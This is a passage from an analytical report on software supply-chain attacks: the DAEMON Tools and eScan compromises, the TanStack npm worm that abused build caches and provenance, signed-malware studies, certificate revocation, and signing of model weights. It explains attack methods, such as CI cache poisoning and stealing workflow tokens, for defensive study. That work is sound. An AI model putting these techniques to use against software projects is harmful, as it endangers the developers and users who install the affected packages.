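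Some of the commands that installed this backdoor contained typing errors, one of which would have stopped it from starting. Kaspersky took the errors as a sign that a person had typed the commands for individual victims. At one target, an educational institution in Russia, the attackers used the backdoor to install a more capable one, which Kaspersky named QUIC RAT.

The information collector contained text in Chinese, but Kaspersky did not attribute the attack to any known group. It could not say whether the attackers wanted to spy on the organisations or extort money from them.

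Detection took about a month, which Kaspersky compared with the time taken to detect the 3CX attack. Disc Soft advised users of the free edition to uninstall it, run a full antivirus scan and install version 12.6. Kaspersky advised organisations to examine every machine that had DAEMON Tools installed for unusual activity since 8 April. As with CCleaner, the dozen or so machines that had received a second stage needed closer examination.

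### Two hours of malicious eScan updates

MicroWorld Technologies, which makes eScan, describes a much shorter attack. According to its advisory, quoted in *How a Compromised eScan Update Enabled Multi‑Stage Malware and Blockchain C2* (Ng, 2026), someone gained access to a regional update server and an "incorrect file" ended up among the updates. Customers who downloaded updates from the affected servers during a two-hour window on 20 January 2026 received the file.

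The file, Reload.exe, replaced a genuine eScan component of the same name. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026) explains that the replacement tried to cut eScan off from its update servers and set the antivirus to ignore the main Windows and program folders. It then checked the machine for analysis tools and certain security products, including Kaspersky's. If it found none, it installed a program that could fetch more malware. Another component changed eScan's record of its last update to the current date to hide from the user that updates had stopped.

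The malware blocked updates, so some customers had to contact MicroWorld for a patch and install it by hand, according to Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise* (2026). MicroWorld rebuilt the server and changed its access credentials. Help Net Security asked how the intruders had got in, but had not received an answer when it published the article.

The extent of the damage is uncertain. The security company Morphisec said the attack had targeted all of its customers who used eScan, while MicroWorld said only a small subset of its customers had received the update. Both statements can be true, since Morphisec protects only some of eScan's users. Kaspersky found hundreds of affected machines, mostly in India, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and the Philippines. Ng's employer, Darktrace, saw affected customers only in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Evidently, either the "regional"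 server reached well beyond one region or the attackers used more than one server.

### The dispute over eScan's signature

Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported Morphisec's finding that the malicious packages were "allegedly digitally signed using a compromised eScan certificate". Morphisec advised organisations to stop trusting that certificate. Help Net Security wrote that the altered component "was signed", but did not say whether the signature passed verification.

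Kaspersky disagreed. It examined the file and called its signature fake and invalid.

*When Security Software Becomes the Threat* (2026), by Dream, another security company, takes a position between the two. Dream linked the update to an eScan certificate but found the certificate "invalid in certain verification scenarios". It thought this might indicate misuse or tampering, and said nobody could establish the certificate's exact status for certain.

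In a public test on 27 January, ANY.RUN (2026), a service that runs suspicious files on an isolated computer and records what they do, flagged a copy of Reload.exe for having an untrusted certificate. Kaspersky and Dream published different kinds of digest for the files they found, but ANY.RUN gives both kinds for its copy. One matches an entry on Kaspersky's list and the other an entry on Dream's. All three therefore had this copy, so a difference between files is unlikely to explain why Kaspersky and Dream described the signature differently. Morphisec may have examined another copy, as Kaspersky lists four.

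The attackers could have produced a signature in eScan's name in several ways, and the usual checks would treat each differently:

| Origin of the signature | Does the digest match? | Does the certificate lead to a trusted root? |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers signed the file with eScan's stolen key | Yes | Yes, until the CA revokes it |
| They copied the signature from a genuine eScan file | No | Yes |
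| They signed with their own key and a homemade certificate in eScan's name | Yes | No |

A copied signature would explain much of the disagreement. Anyone can attach eScan's public certificate to another file. An analyst who looked only at the name on the certificate would see eScan, while one who compared the digests would see that the signature failed. Verification tools also differ in strictness. VirusTotal says it checks Windows signatures more strictly than some local tools, and reports a signed file as unsigned if somebody has tampered with it.

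The attackers could still have used a stolen key. ANY.RUN ran its test a week after the attack, and the label "untrusted" could also mean that the certificate was genuine but the CA had revoked it in the meantime. In that case, Dream's results would have been mixed because some tools checked the list of revoked certificates and others did not.

The signature was probably invalid. Kaspersky says so explicitly, the ANY.RUN result is consistent with that, and MicroWorld describes a breach of an update server, where an intruder would not normally find a signing key. But Kaspersky doesn't explain which check failed, and none of the companies has publicly reconciled the accounts, so the question is still in dispute.

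If the attackers had eScan's key, customers needed to distrust the certificate, because the attackers could use the key to sign more malware. If the attackers had only copied a signature, distrusting the certificate would add no protection against Reload.exe, which already failed the signature check, and might cause security software to block genuine eScan files.

### How a file with a bad signature could run

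Windows reserves its strict signature rules for drivers, so an invalid signature doesn't stop most ordinary programs from running. In ANY.RUN's test, for example, Windows 10 started Reload.exe despite the untrusted certificate. The test provides little information about the malware itself, because ANY.RUN started the file from a temporary folder, and Kaspersky found that it quits unless it is in the Program Files folder.

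Microsoft explains that SmartScreen, a Windows feature that judges programs partly by their reputation, shows more warnings when people download and run unsigned or unknown programs. But no eScan customer chose to download Reload.exe or clicked on it. Customers had already given the antivirus permission to replace its own files. Its updater fetched Reload.exe from a genuine eScan server and replaced the old component with it, and according to Kaspersky, other parts of eScan then launched it.

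If the signature was invalid, the eScan updater either didn't check it or ignored the result. MicroWorld has not said which. The updater may have relied on the file coming from the right server, or it may have checked the update package but not the programs inside it. Ng saw affected devices download packages from eScan's servers just before contacting the attackers, but she doesn't say whether the packages themselves were signed.

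MicroWorld stressed that the incident did not involve a vulnerability in eScan, according to MalwareTips' *eScan confirms update server breached to push malicious update* (2026), a copy of a BleepingComputer report. That is hard to accept if the signature was invalid, because an updater that installs a badly signed replacement for one of its own components is flawed, even if intruders also need access to the server to exploit it. Attackers had already exploited a vulnerability in eScan in 2024 to install a backdoor and cryptocurrency-mining software, according to Help Net Security.

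MicroWorld could fix this fairly easily by making the updater refuse to install any program that lacks a valid signature under eScan's own certificate. With that check, an intruder who controlled the update server but had no signing key could have interrupted updates but not delivered malware. The same check in DAEMON Tools would have accepted all eight infected installers, because the programs inside them had valid signatures from AVB Disc Soft.

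## npm and PyPI packages with valid build provenance

On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, an open-source project that makes tools for building websites. These versions carried valid build provenance, a signed statement of where, how and from what source a build system produced a file. A plain signature, like the one on DAEMON Tools, names only the signer.

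TanStack publishes on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. The malware was a worm that stole passwords and keys from the machines of people who installed it, and published infected versions of any packages they maintained. Researchers called the wave Mini Shai-Hulud. It spread to other npm projects and to PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python, and reached the AI companies Mistral and OpenAI.

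### What provenance adds to a signature

Many open-source projects now build their releases with a service such as GitHub Actions instead of on a developer's computer. The service runs a workflow, a scripted series of steps, on a temporary machine. Provenance records which repository, workflow and commit (a saved version of the source code) produced each released file.

The signer is also different. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), about PyPI's adoption of provenance, explains that the identity behind the signature belongs to a machine process, such as the workflow release.yml in a particular GitHub repository. Signing works roughly like this:

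1. The workflow asks GitHub for an identity token, a short-lived credential that confirms which repository and workflow are running.
2. Software in the workflow creates a new signing key. It sends the matching public key and the token to the certificate authority of Sigstore, an open-source signing project.
3. The authority checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that names the workflow.
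4. The software signs a statement containing the package's digest and the details of the build, then destroys the key.

Nobody has to store a signing key for years, so there is much less to steal, and a key copied after a release would be useless to a thief. Provenance also exposes lookalike packages. SLSA (2026), the scheme that defines levels of provenance, points out that an attacker who registers one can't produce provenance from the genuine repository.

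Many projects also use the workflow's identity to upload packages, an arrangement called Trusted Publishing. The registry accepts packages from the named workflow, so the project doesn't need to store an upload password. But any code running inside the workflow can both publish a package and obtain genuine provenance for it.

### How the attackers got genuine provenance

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project by submitting a pull request. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attacker submitted one on the morning of 11 May. TanStack's ordinary test workflow needed a maintainer's approval to run and never received it. Another workflow, which measured the size of the built program, started automatically and ran the attacker's code.

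That workflow's author had foreseen some of the danger and given it read-only permissions, but these didn't stop it from writing to the build cache, which stores downloaded components for workflows to reuse. The attacker's code put altered components in the cache, where TanStack's release workflow would later look for them. The attacker then removed all the changes from the pull request and closed it, but the altered components stayed in the cache.

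Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted two unrelated fixes, and each one started the release workflow. Both runs loaded the altered components, which took the identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish malicious packages directly to npm. The tests failed in both runs, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step.

According to TanStack's security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), nobody modified the npm publish workflow. The attackers' code ran inside it with all of its permissions, so this description is more accurate than TanStack's statement that "the npm publish workflow itself was not compromised".

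The post-mortem dates from the day of the attack, when TanStack had not yet checked the logs to confirm that the size-measuring workflow had written to the cache. SLSA's account relies on TanStack's, so it doesn't confirm this step independently.

### An accurate record of a compromised build

The malicious packages had accurate provenance, which listed a GitHub-hosted machine as the builder and gave TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. SLSA says nobody could have distinguished this provenance from that of TanStack's legitimate packages.

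A reader might still have wrongly concluded that TanStack meant to publish the packages, or that their contents came from the source code on the main branch. That code was clean, but each package contained an extra file of about 2.3 megabytes that was missing from the package's own list of contents. Provenance linked the package to a workflow run that had started from TanStack's source code, but it didn't show that the run had added nothing else. Provenance for the infected Orion updates would have had the same weakness, because SUNSPOT also worked inside the genuine build.

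StepSecurity, which analysed the attack, explained that provenance "confirms which pipeline produced the artifact", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. Evil Martians, a software consultancy, tells developers that the right publishing method earns them a green check mark on npm's website, which they can use as a marketing advantage. Users who see the check mark will probably think the package is safe, though provenance doesn't establish that.

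### The wider wave and Mistral's Python package

The security company SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) reported that the attackers had also compromised two packages on PyPI, Mistral's official Python library and guardrails-ai. SafeDep counted over 400 malicious versions on npm. VentureBeat gives a similar count by another company, Mend, of 403 malicious versions of 172 packages across both registries. Nobody has published a reliable count of the people who installed them, and TanStack listed the number for its own packages as an open question.

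VentureBeat also wrote that every malicious version had valid provenance. There is good evidence of this for TanStack's 84 versions, about a fifth of the total, but Mistral's Python package seems to be an exception. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) records that Mistral's repository had no source code for version 2.4.6 and no workflow run that could have built it. Whoever uploaded it bypassed Mistral's normal release process, which uses Trusted Publishing. According to PyPI's *Producing attestations*, PyPI refuses provenance from any signer that isn't a Trusted Publisher, so the malicious version probably had no provenance.

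Mistral (2026) found that the attack involved an affected developer's device but not Mistral's own infrastructure. This suggests that the attackers used a credential stolen from the device, though Mistral doesn't confirm it. The Python package was available for roughly three hours and stole credentials from Linux machines when a program loaded it. The attackers also published nine malicious versions of Mistral's npm packages, but they didn't work because they relied on a file that didn't exist.

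The package harmed only people who used Mistral's library. LiteLLM, a tool for calling many companies' AI models, was unaffected because it connects to Mistral's service directly, according to its *Security Update*.

### What a stricter check could have rejected

SLSA's defence is that provenance is evidence of what happened, and the recipient has to decide whether that is good enough. This is fair, because provenance was never meant to certify that a package is harmless or that its maker approved it.

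Provenance helps with investigation, at least in principle. TanStack's provenance included the workflow's name, while the CCleaner investigators had only a build path. TanStack identified the two runs and, within about two hours of the first public report, the flaw that had let the attacker in. But TanStack doesn't credit provenance for this in its post-mortem, and its staff also had GitHub and npm records.

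The SLSA project also disputes reports, including StepSecurity's and VentureBeat's, that the packages met SLSA Level 3. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and authenticated provenance. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from interfering with each other and from reaching the signing credentials. A service that met these Level 3 requirements would have blocked the TanStack attack at the cache.

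SLSA is right about its own definitions, but customers would have found the distinction between levels hard to use. If a security company that studied the packages mistook the level, an ordinary developer could easily do the same. A customer who insisted on Level 3 would have had to reject TanStack's legitimate releases too, since they came from the same workflow. On GitHub, a project reaches Level 3 by running its build in a shared workflow, and its users have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

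The table shows what several rules would have done on the day of the attack. The Mistral entries assume its package had no provenance.

| Rule before installing | TanStack's 84 versions | Mistral's Python package |
|---|---|---|
| Require any valid provenance | Accepts | Rejects |
| Require provenance from the project's usual repository and workflow | Accepts | Rejects |
| Require a Level 3 build service | Rejects, along with honest releases | Rejects |
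| Require that the workflow run succeeded | Rejects | Rejects, as there was no run |
| Require a matching rebuild by an independent party | Rejects | Rejects, as there was no source code to rebuild |
| Wait a day before installing new versions | Rejects | Rejects |

Requiring provenance from a package's usual workflow would probably have protected Mistral's users, but it would not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the attackers used TanStack's usual workflow.

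Checking whether the run succeeded would have exposed the malicious TanStack packages, but standard tools for verifying provenance don't do this. The check would also have had to wait for the run to finish, because npm received the two batches of malicious packages eight and six seconds before their respective runs failed. TanStack considers itself lucky, since a more careful attacker would not have broken the tests.

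An independent rebuild is the strongest of these checks, and SolarWinds now builds its software three times for the same reason. SLSA describes outside parties who build packages from the same source on their own machines. Those machines would not have shared TanStack's altered cache, so their copies would have lacked the extra file. Comparing their copies with the published package is straightforward only where separate builds of the same source give identical results.

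Waiting a day before installing an update helps only if someone else finds the malware in that time. This took about half an hour with TanStack but far longer with DAEMON Tools and SolarWinds, so a short delay doesn't protect against a patient attacker.

### OpenAI's signing keys

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware infected two employees' devices. The attackers got into some of the internal source code repositories these employees could use and copied what OpenAI calls limited credential material. The repositories contained certificates for signing OpenAI's apps, and the company says the attack affected its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI found no malware signed with its certificates and no changes to its software.

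When the attack happened, OpenAI was introducing a waiting period before computers could install newly released packages, along with a provenance check on new packages. The two infected devices didn't have the updated settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. The waiting period is probably what would have blocked it, because TanStack's provenance would have passed an ordinary check.

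The keys needed replacing even though nobody had seen them misused. OpenAI announced on 13 May that it would revoke its old macOS certificate on 12 June, which gave users a month to update. During that month a thief with the key could still have signed a fake OpenAI app, but OpenAI had arranged for Apple to refuse to notarize anything new under the old certificate, so macOS would block the fake by default. OpenAI also reviewed past notarizations and found none it didn't recognise.

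This was a reasonable compromise between disrupting users and leaving a stolen key valid, and OpenAI said it would revoke earlier if it saw misuse. The argument doesn't apply to Windows, which has no notarization, and OpenAI's announcement gives no date for revoking its Windows certificate. A short-lived key tied to a workflow would have avoided the problem, because the repository would have held no long-lived key to steal.

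### Human approval before publishing

TanStack also found that once a project has set up Trusted Publishing, nobody reviews individual releases, and any code that runs in the workflow can publish. TanStack's maintainers had planned to release new versions that evening, but they never saw the ones the attackers uploaded.

After an earlier wave of attacks, PyPI (2025) advised projects to consider requiring a person's approval before their workflows publish. In December 2025, GitHub, which owns npm, promised "staged publishing", in which npm holds a new version until an owner approves it with a second login factor (*Strengthening supply chain security*, 2025). npm introduced it on 20 May 2026, nine days after the TanStack attack (Claburn, 2026, *NPM registry sets stage for more secure package publishing*).

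The day before, npm had cancelled all access tokens that could publish packages without a second login factor and urged maintainers to adopt Trusted Publishing, according to VPN Central's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. These measures help against stolen tokens, but they would not have helped TanStack, which already used Trusted Publishing and lost no npm tokens.

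Staged publishing would have given TanStack's maintainers a chance to stop the release, but they had just accepted two fixes and were expecting new versions of their packages. The provenance would have shown the right repository and workflow. To catch the attack, they would have had to notice that the workflow had failed, or open a package and find the extra file.

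## How the incidents compare

In each of the five attacks in the table below, customers received malware with the vendor's valid signature, so signature checks did not expose the attack. The table leaves out eScan because its signature was probably invalid, and TanStack because its packages carried build provenance instead of a vendor's signature. "Unknown" means that nobody has publicly established the answer.

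| | CCleaner, 2017 | ASUS, 2018 | SolarWinds, 2020 | 3CX, 2023 | DAEMON Tools, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attackers changed | Start-up code, during the build | A finished program from 2015 | One source file, during compilation | Two outside libraries, at an unknown point in the build | Start-up code, at an unknown point |
| Did the reviewed source stay clean? | Probably | Probably; the attackers didn't need it | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
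| How they got a signature | Piriform's systems signed the build | Unknown: copied keys or an ASUS machine | SolarWinds signed the build | 3CX's build servers signed it | Unknown |
| Release to public disclosure | 34 days | About 9 months | About 9 months | At least a week | About 4 weeks |
| Who noticed, and how | Morphisec and Cisco Talos, from behaviour on customers' machines | Kaspersky, with new detection technology | FireEye, from a login with an unfamiliar phone | SentinelOne, CrowdStrike and others, from the running app | Kaspersky, which found infected installers |
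| Recipients attacked further | 40 of 2.27 million | Unknown; over 600 addresses on the target lists | Fewer than 100 of up to 18,000 | Fewer than 10 known; total unknown | About 12 of several thousand |
| Certificate and key | Piriform changed certificates after 5 weeks; revocation of the old one unconfirmed | Certificates still unrevoked at disclosure | The attackers didn't need the key | 3CX changed certificates; Apple revoked the Mac one | Unknown |

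The altered X_TRADER installer, which let the attackers into 3CX, went unreported longer than the others. About 17 months passed between its signing and Mandiant's report, and Mandiant found it only by tracing the 3CX breach back to its source. Ordinary verification could probably have detected a problem in the eScan case, but not in the others.

A valid signature probably also delays discovery, because security products tend to trust signed files. In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitras copied expired signatures from two genuine publishers onto each of five known ransomware files. The copied signatures were invalid, yet 34 antivirus products that had detected the original ransomware missed at least one of the altered copies. Overall detection fell by 20.7%. The sample was small and the products may have improved since, but a valid signature from a familiar vendor probably reduces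 detection more than an invalid one does.

### Why a customer's own tests find nothing

Avast's figures for CCleaner show how rarely a customer could have seen the second stage:

$$\frac{40}{2{,}270{,}000} \approx 0.0000176 \approx 0.002\%$$

That is one machine in 56,750. Some people who downloaded CCleaner never ran the backdoor, so the 1,646,536 PCs that contacted the attackers' server may be a fairer denominator. The rate is then 0.0024%, or about one in 41,000.

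If a company had installed the update on 1,000 test machines, and the attackers had picked their victims at random from everyone who downloaded it, the company would have had a 1.7% chance of seeing the second stage at least once. It would have needed about 39,000 machines for a 50% chance.

The attackers chose machines by company network, not at random, so a test laboratory outside the chosen companies would have seen nothing however many machines it used. Avast wrongly treated its own customers' machines as a representative sample when it judged the second stage. Those customers were about 30% of CCleaner users, so about 12 of the 40 victims would have been among them if the attackers had chosen at random. The victims were PCs at large technology and telecommunications companies, which probably used other security products.

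Even a targeted company could have failed to reproduce the attack. The two companies with the most affected PCs were missing from the target list when investigators obtained the server, and Avast thinks the attackers removed them after delivering the second stage. If so, a clean machine that either company later set up to investigate would have received only the first stage. Avast also counted 83 operator logins to the main server, few on Saturdays and almost none on Sundays, and concluded that running it was someone's regular job. Testers could not have predicted which machines the operators would choose next.

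The first stage was easier to find because it was on every affected machine, but the attackers had also made it hard to detect. According to Cisco Talos, the CCleaner malware recorded a date two days ahead after contacting its server and stayed inactive until then, so a tester who ran the program again the next day would have seen no traffic. It also labelled its traffic as bound for a genuine Piriform website. The Mac malware in 3CX waited at least a week before contacting its server, and the ASUS malware contacted its server only from machines on its list.

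A customer testing an update should therefore look for code or network connections the program doesn't need, because waiting for visible harm works only if the customer is a target. Morphisec and Cisco Talos caught the malicious CCleaner update from its first-stage behaviour, without having seen the second stage.

The worm in TanStack's npm packages, by contrast, attacked everyone who installed them, and somebody reported it within about half an hour. It was probably caught sooner partly because it didn't select its targets, and partly because outsiders can inspect an npm package much more easily than a compiled Windows program.

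### Which comparison would have caught each change

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an open-source industry body, keeps a catalogue of supply-chain attacks. Its entry on CCleaner, *Foxif/CCleaner*, lists the version control system and the packaging step among the places the attackers could have compromised. The place matters because a check that catches one kind of change can miss another.

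At SolarWinds, and probably at Piriform, the attackers altered what the compiler read. A second build on an uncompromised machine would have exposed the change, but the vendor's archive would have held the same malicious file that customers received. At ASUS the attackers altered a finished program, so the archive would have exposed the change, but a second build would not have. 3CX could have detected its two altered libraries without either check by comparing them with the official copies.

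### How common signed malware is

Famous attacks are a poor guide to how often malware carries a valid signature. *Certified Malware*, the first systematic count, used Symantec's records from 10.9 million computers. It included only files that at least 20 antivirus engines flagged as malicious, and left out adware and similar programs. It found 325 signed malicious files. Of these, 136 had defective signatures, most of them apparently copied from other files. The other 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 certificates.

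The researchers treated a certificate as stolen if it had signed both malware and legitimate programs, and put 72 of the 111 in this group. Certificate authorities (CAs) had issued another 27 to impostors, who mostly used the names of real companies. Three more belonged to developers whose machines were infected with Induc, a virus that altered files used by the compiler for the Delphi programming language. The developers compiled the virus into their programs and signed them, much as SolarWinds did with SUNBURST. The researchers found Induc on 93,016 machines, only 180 of which had the Delphi compiler. They describe this as a 517-fold amplification, though they didn't trace the other infections back to those 180 machines.

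The count of three certificates out of 111 probably missed the most careful attacks, so compromised builds may be more common than it suggests. Only one engine detected the CCleaner backdoor when it became public, so it would have fallen far short of the threshold of 20.

*Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the newest measurement and much larger, covering 3,216,113 malicious Windows files with signatures, more than three-quarters of them signed after 2017. Over half were adware or other unwanted programs. Among the actual malware, 228,206 files had signatures under certificates from recognised CAs, and the researchers linked 7,010 of these to a stolen key or a break-in at a publisher's signing machine. They relied mainly on the reasons CAs give for revoking certificates, which are often missing, and couldn't classify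 about 95% of the files. Their data therefore can't establish how many vendors have been compromised in the way Piriform and ASUS were.

Malware signed with stolen keys went undetected longest. On average, 66 days passed between signing and the first detection on VirusTotal, compared with 25 days when attackers had obtained a certificate in a real company's name and 39 when they had invented a company. This fits the idea that a known publisher's name delays detection, though attackers who steal keys may simply be more skilled.

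Criminals can get a valid signature without breaking into a vendor, by buying a code-signing certificate on the underground market. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Gates and colleagues, 2018) studies four leading sellers of these certificates, and *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) quotes prices of $350 to $1,000 for ordinary ones. A bought certificate gets malware past a signature check, but only a break-in also gives the attacker access to millions of customers who already use the vendor's product and install its updates.

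### Slow and incomplete revocation

*The Broken Shield* measured how quickly CAs revoke certificates that have signed malware. Its researchers checked 215 revocation lists every day from April to September 2017, and for each newly revoked certificate they looked up when VirusTotal had first received malware signed with it. The median delay was 38 days, but a few very long delays, up to 1,553 days, raised the average to 171.4 days. Industry rules gave CAs seven days to revoke, unless the certificate's owner had a good reason for delay. These figures understate the problem, because the study could measure delays only for certificates that CAs eventually revoked.

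Most certificates used to sign malware are never revoked. Zhao and colleagues found that CAs had revoked 2,072 of 11,797 (17.56%). *Certified Malware* reported a higher rate, 27 of 111 (about 24%), but its sample was too small to show that the rate has since fallen.

CAs also sometimes set revocation dates too late. *The Broken Shield* examined 891 "soft" revocations, which leave signatures valid if they were timestamped before a chosen date. In 45 of them, the date was too late to cover all the known malware, so the signatures on 250 malicious files stayed valid. (The paper's summary gives 62 certificates and 402 files without explaining the difference.) Zhao and colleagues found late dates on 322 of 1,354 revoked certificates that had signed timestamped malware.

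A "hard" revocation avoids this error by cancelling every signature the certificate ever made, including those on the vendor's legitimate programs. For Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 and signed with stolen keys, the CA chose a compromise. It revoked the certificate from the malware's signing date, which also invalidated every legitimate program signed after that date. According to *The Broken Shield*, Windows treats a program with a revoked certificate as unsigned and warns that its publisher is unknown, so much of the harm falls on the vendors whose keys were stolen.

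Revoking a certificate becomes more disruptive with every legitimate file the vendor signs. ASUS had signed at least 3,000 with the certificates its attackers used. Zhao and colleagues found that 77.78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign legitimate software after the theft, often because the owner didn't know about it. To avoid disruption, the vendor has to get re-signed copies to its customers before the CA revokes the certificate, as Piriform did with CCleaner 5.35. The new signature was that version's only change, according to gHacks' *CCleaner 5.35 released with new digital signature* (2017). But the free edition of CCleaner couldn't update itself, as Avast's *Update to the CCleaner 5.33.6162 Security Incident* (2017) acknowledges, so its users had to install the new version by hand.

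This may be why CAs revoke stolen certificates least often. *Certified Malware* reports that CAs had revoked 15.3% of the stolen certificates, 40.9% of those issued in a real company's name and 80% of those issued to shell companies, which have no honest customers for a revocation to affect. However, there were only five shell companies. CAs may also have revoked fewer stolen certificates because they knew less about the thefts. When the researchers wrote to 23 owners of apparently stolen certificates, eight replied, and only three of them already knew about the misuse.

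A CA that waits may lose the chance to revoke. By default, Windows accepts only revocation lists signed with the key of the intermediate certificate that issued the vendor's certificate. Once the intermediate certificate expires, the CA may have to destroy that key, and then it can't publish a revocation that Windows will accept. Signatures on timestamped malware then stay valid indefinitely. Zhao and colleagues call certificates that can no longer be revoked "ghost certificates", and counted 3,789 among the 9,725 unrevoked certificates that had signed malware, or 39%. One major CA confirmed to them that it could no longer revoke a certificate they had reported, because its intermediate certificate had expired.

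## How model weights are signed today

Developers who sign model weights use digests, keys and certificates, as software vendors do, but they sign a whole folder of files instead of one program. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for these signatures, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the format works with any type of model and with whatever signing keys a company already has.

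### From a folder of files to one signature

A released model usually consists of several large weight files, a settings file, a tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes) and documentation. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if the developer signed each file separately, someone could combine validly signed files from different releases. It adds that signing everything as one huge package would force customers to download and check all of it even if they needed only part.

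OMS signs a manifest, which is a list of the files in a release with the digest of each. The signer's software does the following:

1. It computes the digest of every file in the folder, normally with SHA-256.
2. It writes each file's path next to its digest. This list is the manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into a statement that follows the format of in-toto, an open-source project for recording how people produce software.
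4. It signs the statement and stores the statement and signature together in one envelope.
5. It adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves the result as a separate file.

The developer publishes this file beside the model. The weights themselves don't change, so the method works with any file format.

To verify the model, the customer's software checks the signature on the statement, computes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with the signed list. Red Hat demonstrated this by signing a model and deleting its settings file, after which verification failed.

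Computing the digests takes most of the time, because the software has to read every byte. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the documentation of the standard library for OMS, the software can speed this up by splitting large files into pieces of 1 GB and working on several at once. NVIDIA lists a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 131.43 GB, which would make about 132 pieces. A SHA-256 digest takes up 32 bytes, so the digests for the whole model would need:

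$$132 \times 32 = 4224 \text{ bytes}$$

The signature would therefore cover 131 GB of weights through about 4 kilobytes of digests.

### Files outside the manifest

By default, the library leaves out files that belong to Git, the version control system that many developers use to share models, and the signer can exclude others. According to Sigstore's documentation, exclusions are for files that don't affect the model's behaviour or that the developer won't distribute, but the code accepts any path the signer names. If a developer excluded the settings file and told customers to do the same, an attacker could alter it and the signature would still verify. The 3CX attackers used a similar gap in the signature on a Microsoft library. Customers should therefore check which files a developer's instructions tell them to ignore.

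The library also refuses folders that contain symbolic links (pointers to files stored elsewhere) unless the user allows them. NVIDIA's verification instructions allow them.

If an attacker adds a file instead of altering one, the customer's list of digests has an entry that the signed list lacks, so the two don't match. NVIDIA also uses OMS to sign agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* says strict verification should fail if anyone adds a file after signing. Customers can turn on an option that ignores unsigned files, but NVIDIA advises against it for production releases without a documented reason.

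That advice is sound for models too. When Google announced the library's first stable version in April 2025, it warned that models sometimes come with arbitrary code and that attackers can exploit some file formats to run their own code. With the option on, a folder could contain a malicious file even though every signed file was intact, and the program that loads the model might run that file.

### Which key, and whose

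Sigstore's *model_signing.signing* describes several kinds of key that a signer can use. The choice determines what the customer has to supply and what a valid signature shows.

| Signing method | What the customer supplies | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain key pair | The signer's public key | Someone with the matching signing key signed the files |
| Company certificate | A certificate chain that the customer trusts | Someone with the key of the organisation named in the certificate signed them |
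| Key in a hardware device | The public key or certificate chain | The same as for the methods above; the customer can't tell that a device held the key |
| Sigstore | The expected account or workflow, and the service that vouches for it | Someone using that account, or code running in that workflow, signed them, and a public log recorded it |

According to Sigstore's *model_signing*, signing has default settings but verification has none, because no default would make sense. The customer therefore has to find out from somewhere else which key or identity to expect.

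In a demonstration, Red Hat downloaded a copy of IBM's Granite model, signed it with an ordinary user account and verified it successfully. Anyone can sign anyone's model, so successful verification is useful only if the customer specified the right signer. The customer also has to know that the developer signs all its releases, because otherwise an attacker can publish an altered copy with no signature.

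Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the Sigstore method for every model. As with npm packages, the signer gets a short-lived certificate. Sigstore also records each signature in a transparency log, a public, append-only record. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises developers to watch the log for signatures they didn't make.

Sigstore and Google both overstate what the log achieves. A rogue insider can still release models in the company's name, although Sigstore says the log helps developers prevent this by monitoring signatures. The log only helps the company notice afterwards, if somebody is watching. An attacker could also sign two different versions and give them to different customers, although Google says the log guarantees that every user gets exactly the same model. Both versions could appear in the log and verify, and somebody would have to compare the entries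 to discover that there were two.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, also prefers short-lived certificates. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) cites SolarWinds as a case in which a leaked key let attackers sign malware. This is a mistake. The attackers didn't need the key, so short-lived certificates would not have stopped SUNSPOT.

Company certificates may have another weakness. According to Red Hat, the signature file for a model signed through Sigstore includes the log entry with its time, but the files for other methods include only the public key or the certificates. Without a trusted time in the file, a developer that revoked its certificate would probably have to re-sign all its old models.

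### NVIDIA's catalogue

NVIDIA has the longest record of signing models in this format. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in the NGC Catalog, its hub for downloading models and other AI software, since March 2025. NVIDIA says this made NGC the first major model hub to offer signatures.

NVIDIA signs a model after training, optimisation and packaging, just before publishing it. The signature therefore covers the files that customers receive, but anything that went wrong during optimisation or packaging is already in those files.

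To verify a model, customers install the verification software, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run the check. NVIDIA tells them to download the certificate from NGC, the same service that provides the model. An intruder who controlled NGC could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and a new customer would see a successful verification. A customer who kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice, but might also miss a legitimate replacement if NVIDIA's key had leaked. It would be better if NVIDIA also published the certificate's digest somewhere unconnected to NGC.

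Verifying a signature takes more steps for customers who run models in NIM, NVIDIA's ready-made containers for serving models. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells them to find the 64-character identifier of the version they are running, look up the matching entry in NGC, and download the model and signature from there. This verifies the new copy, not the one the container already downloaded. The container compares its own files with known checksums, but NVIDIA describes that check as separate from the signature.

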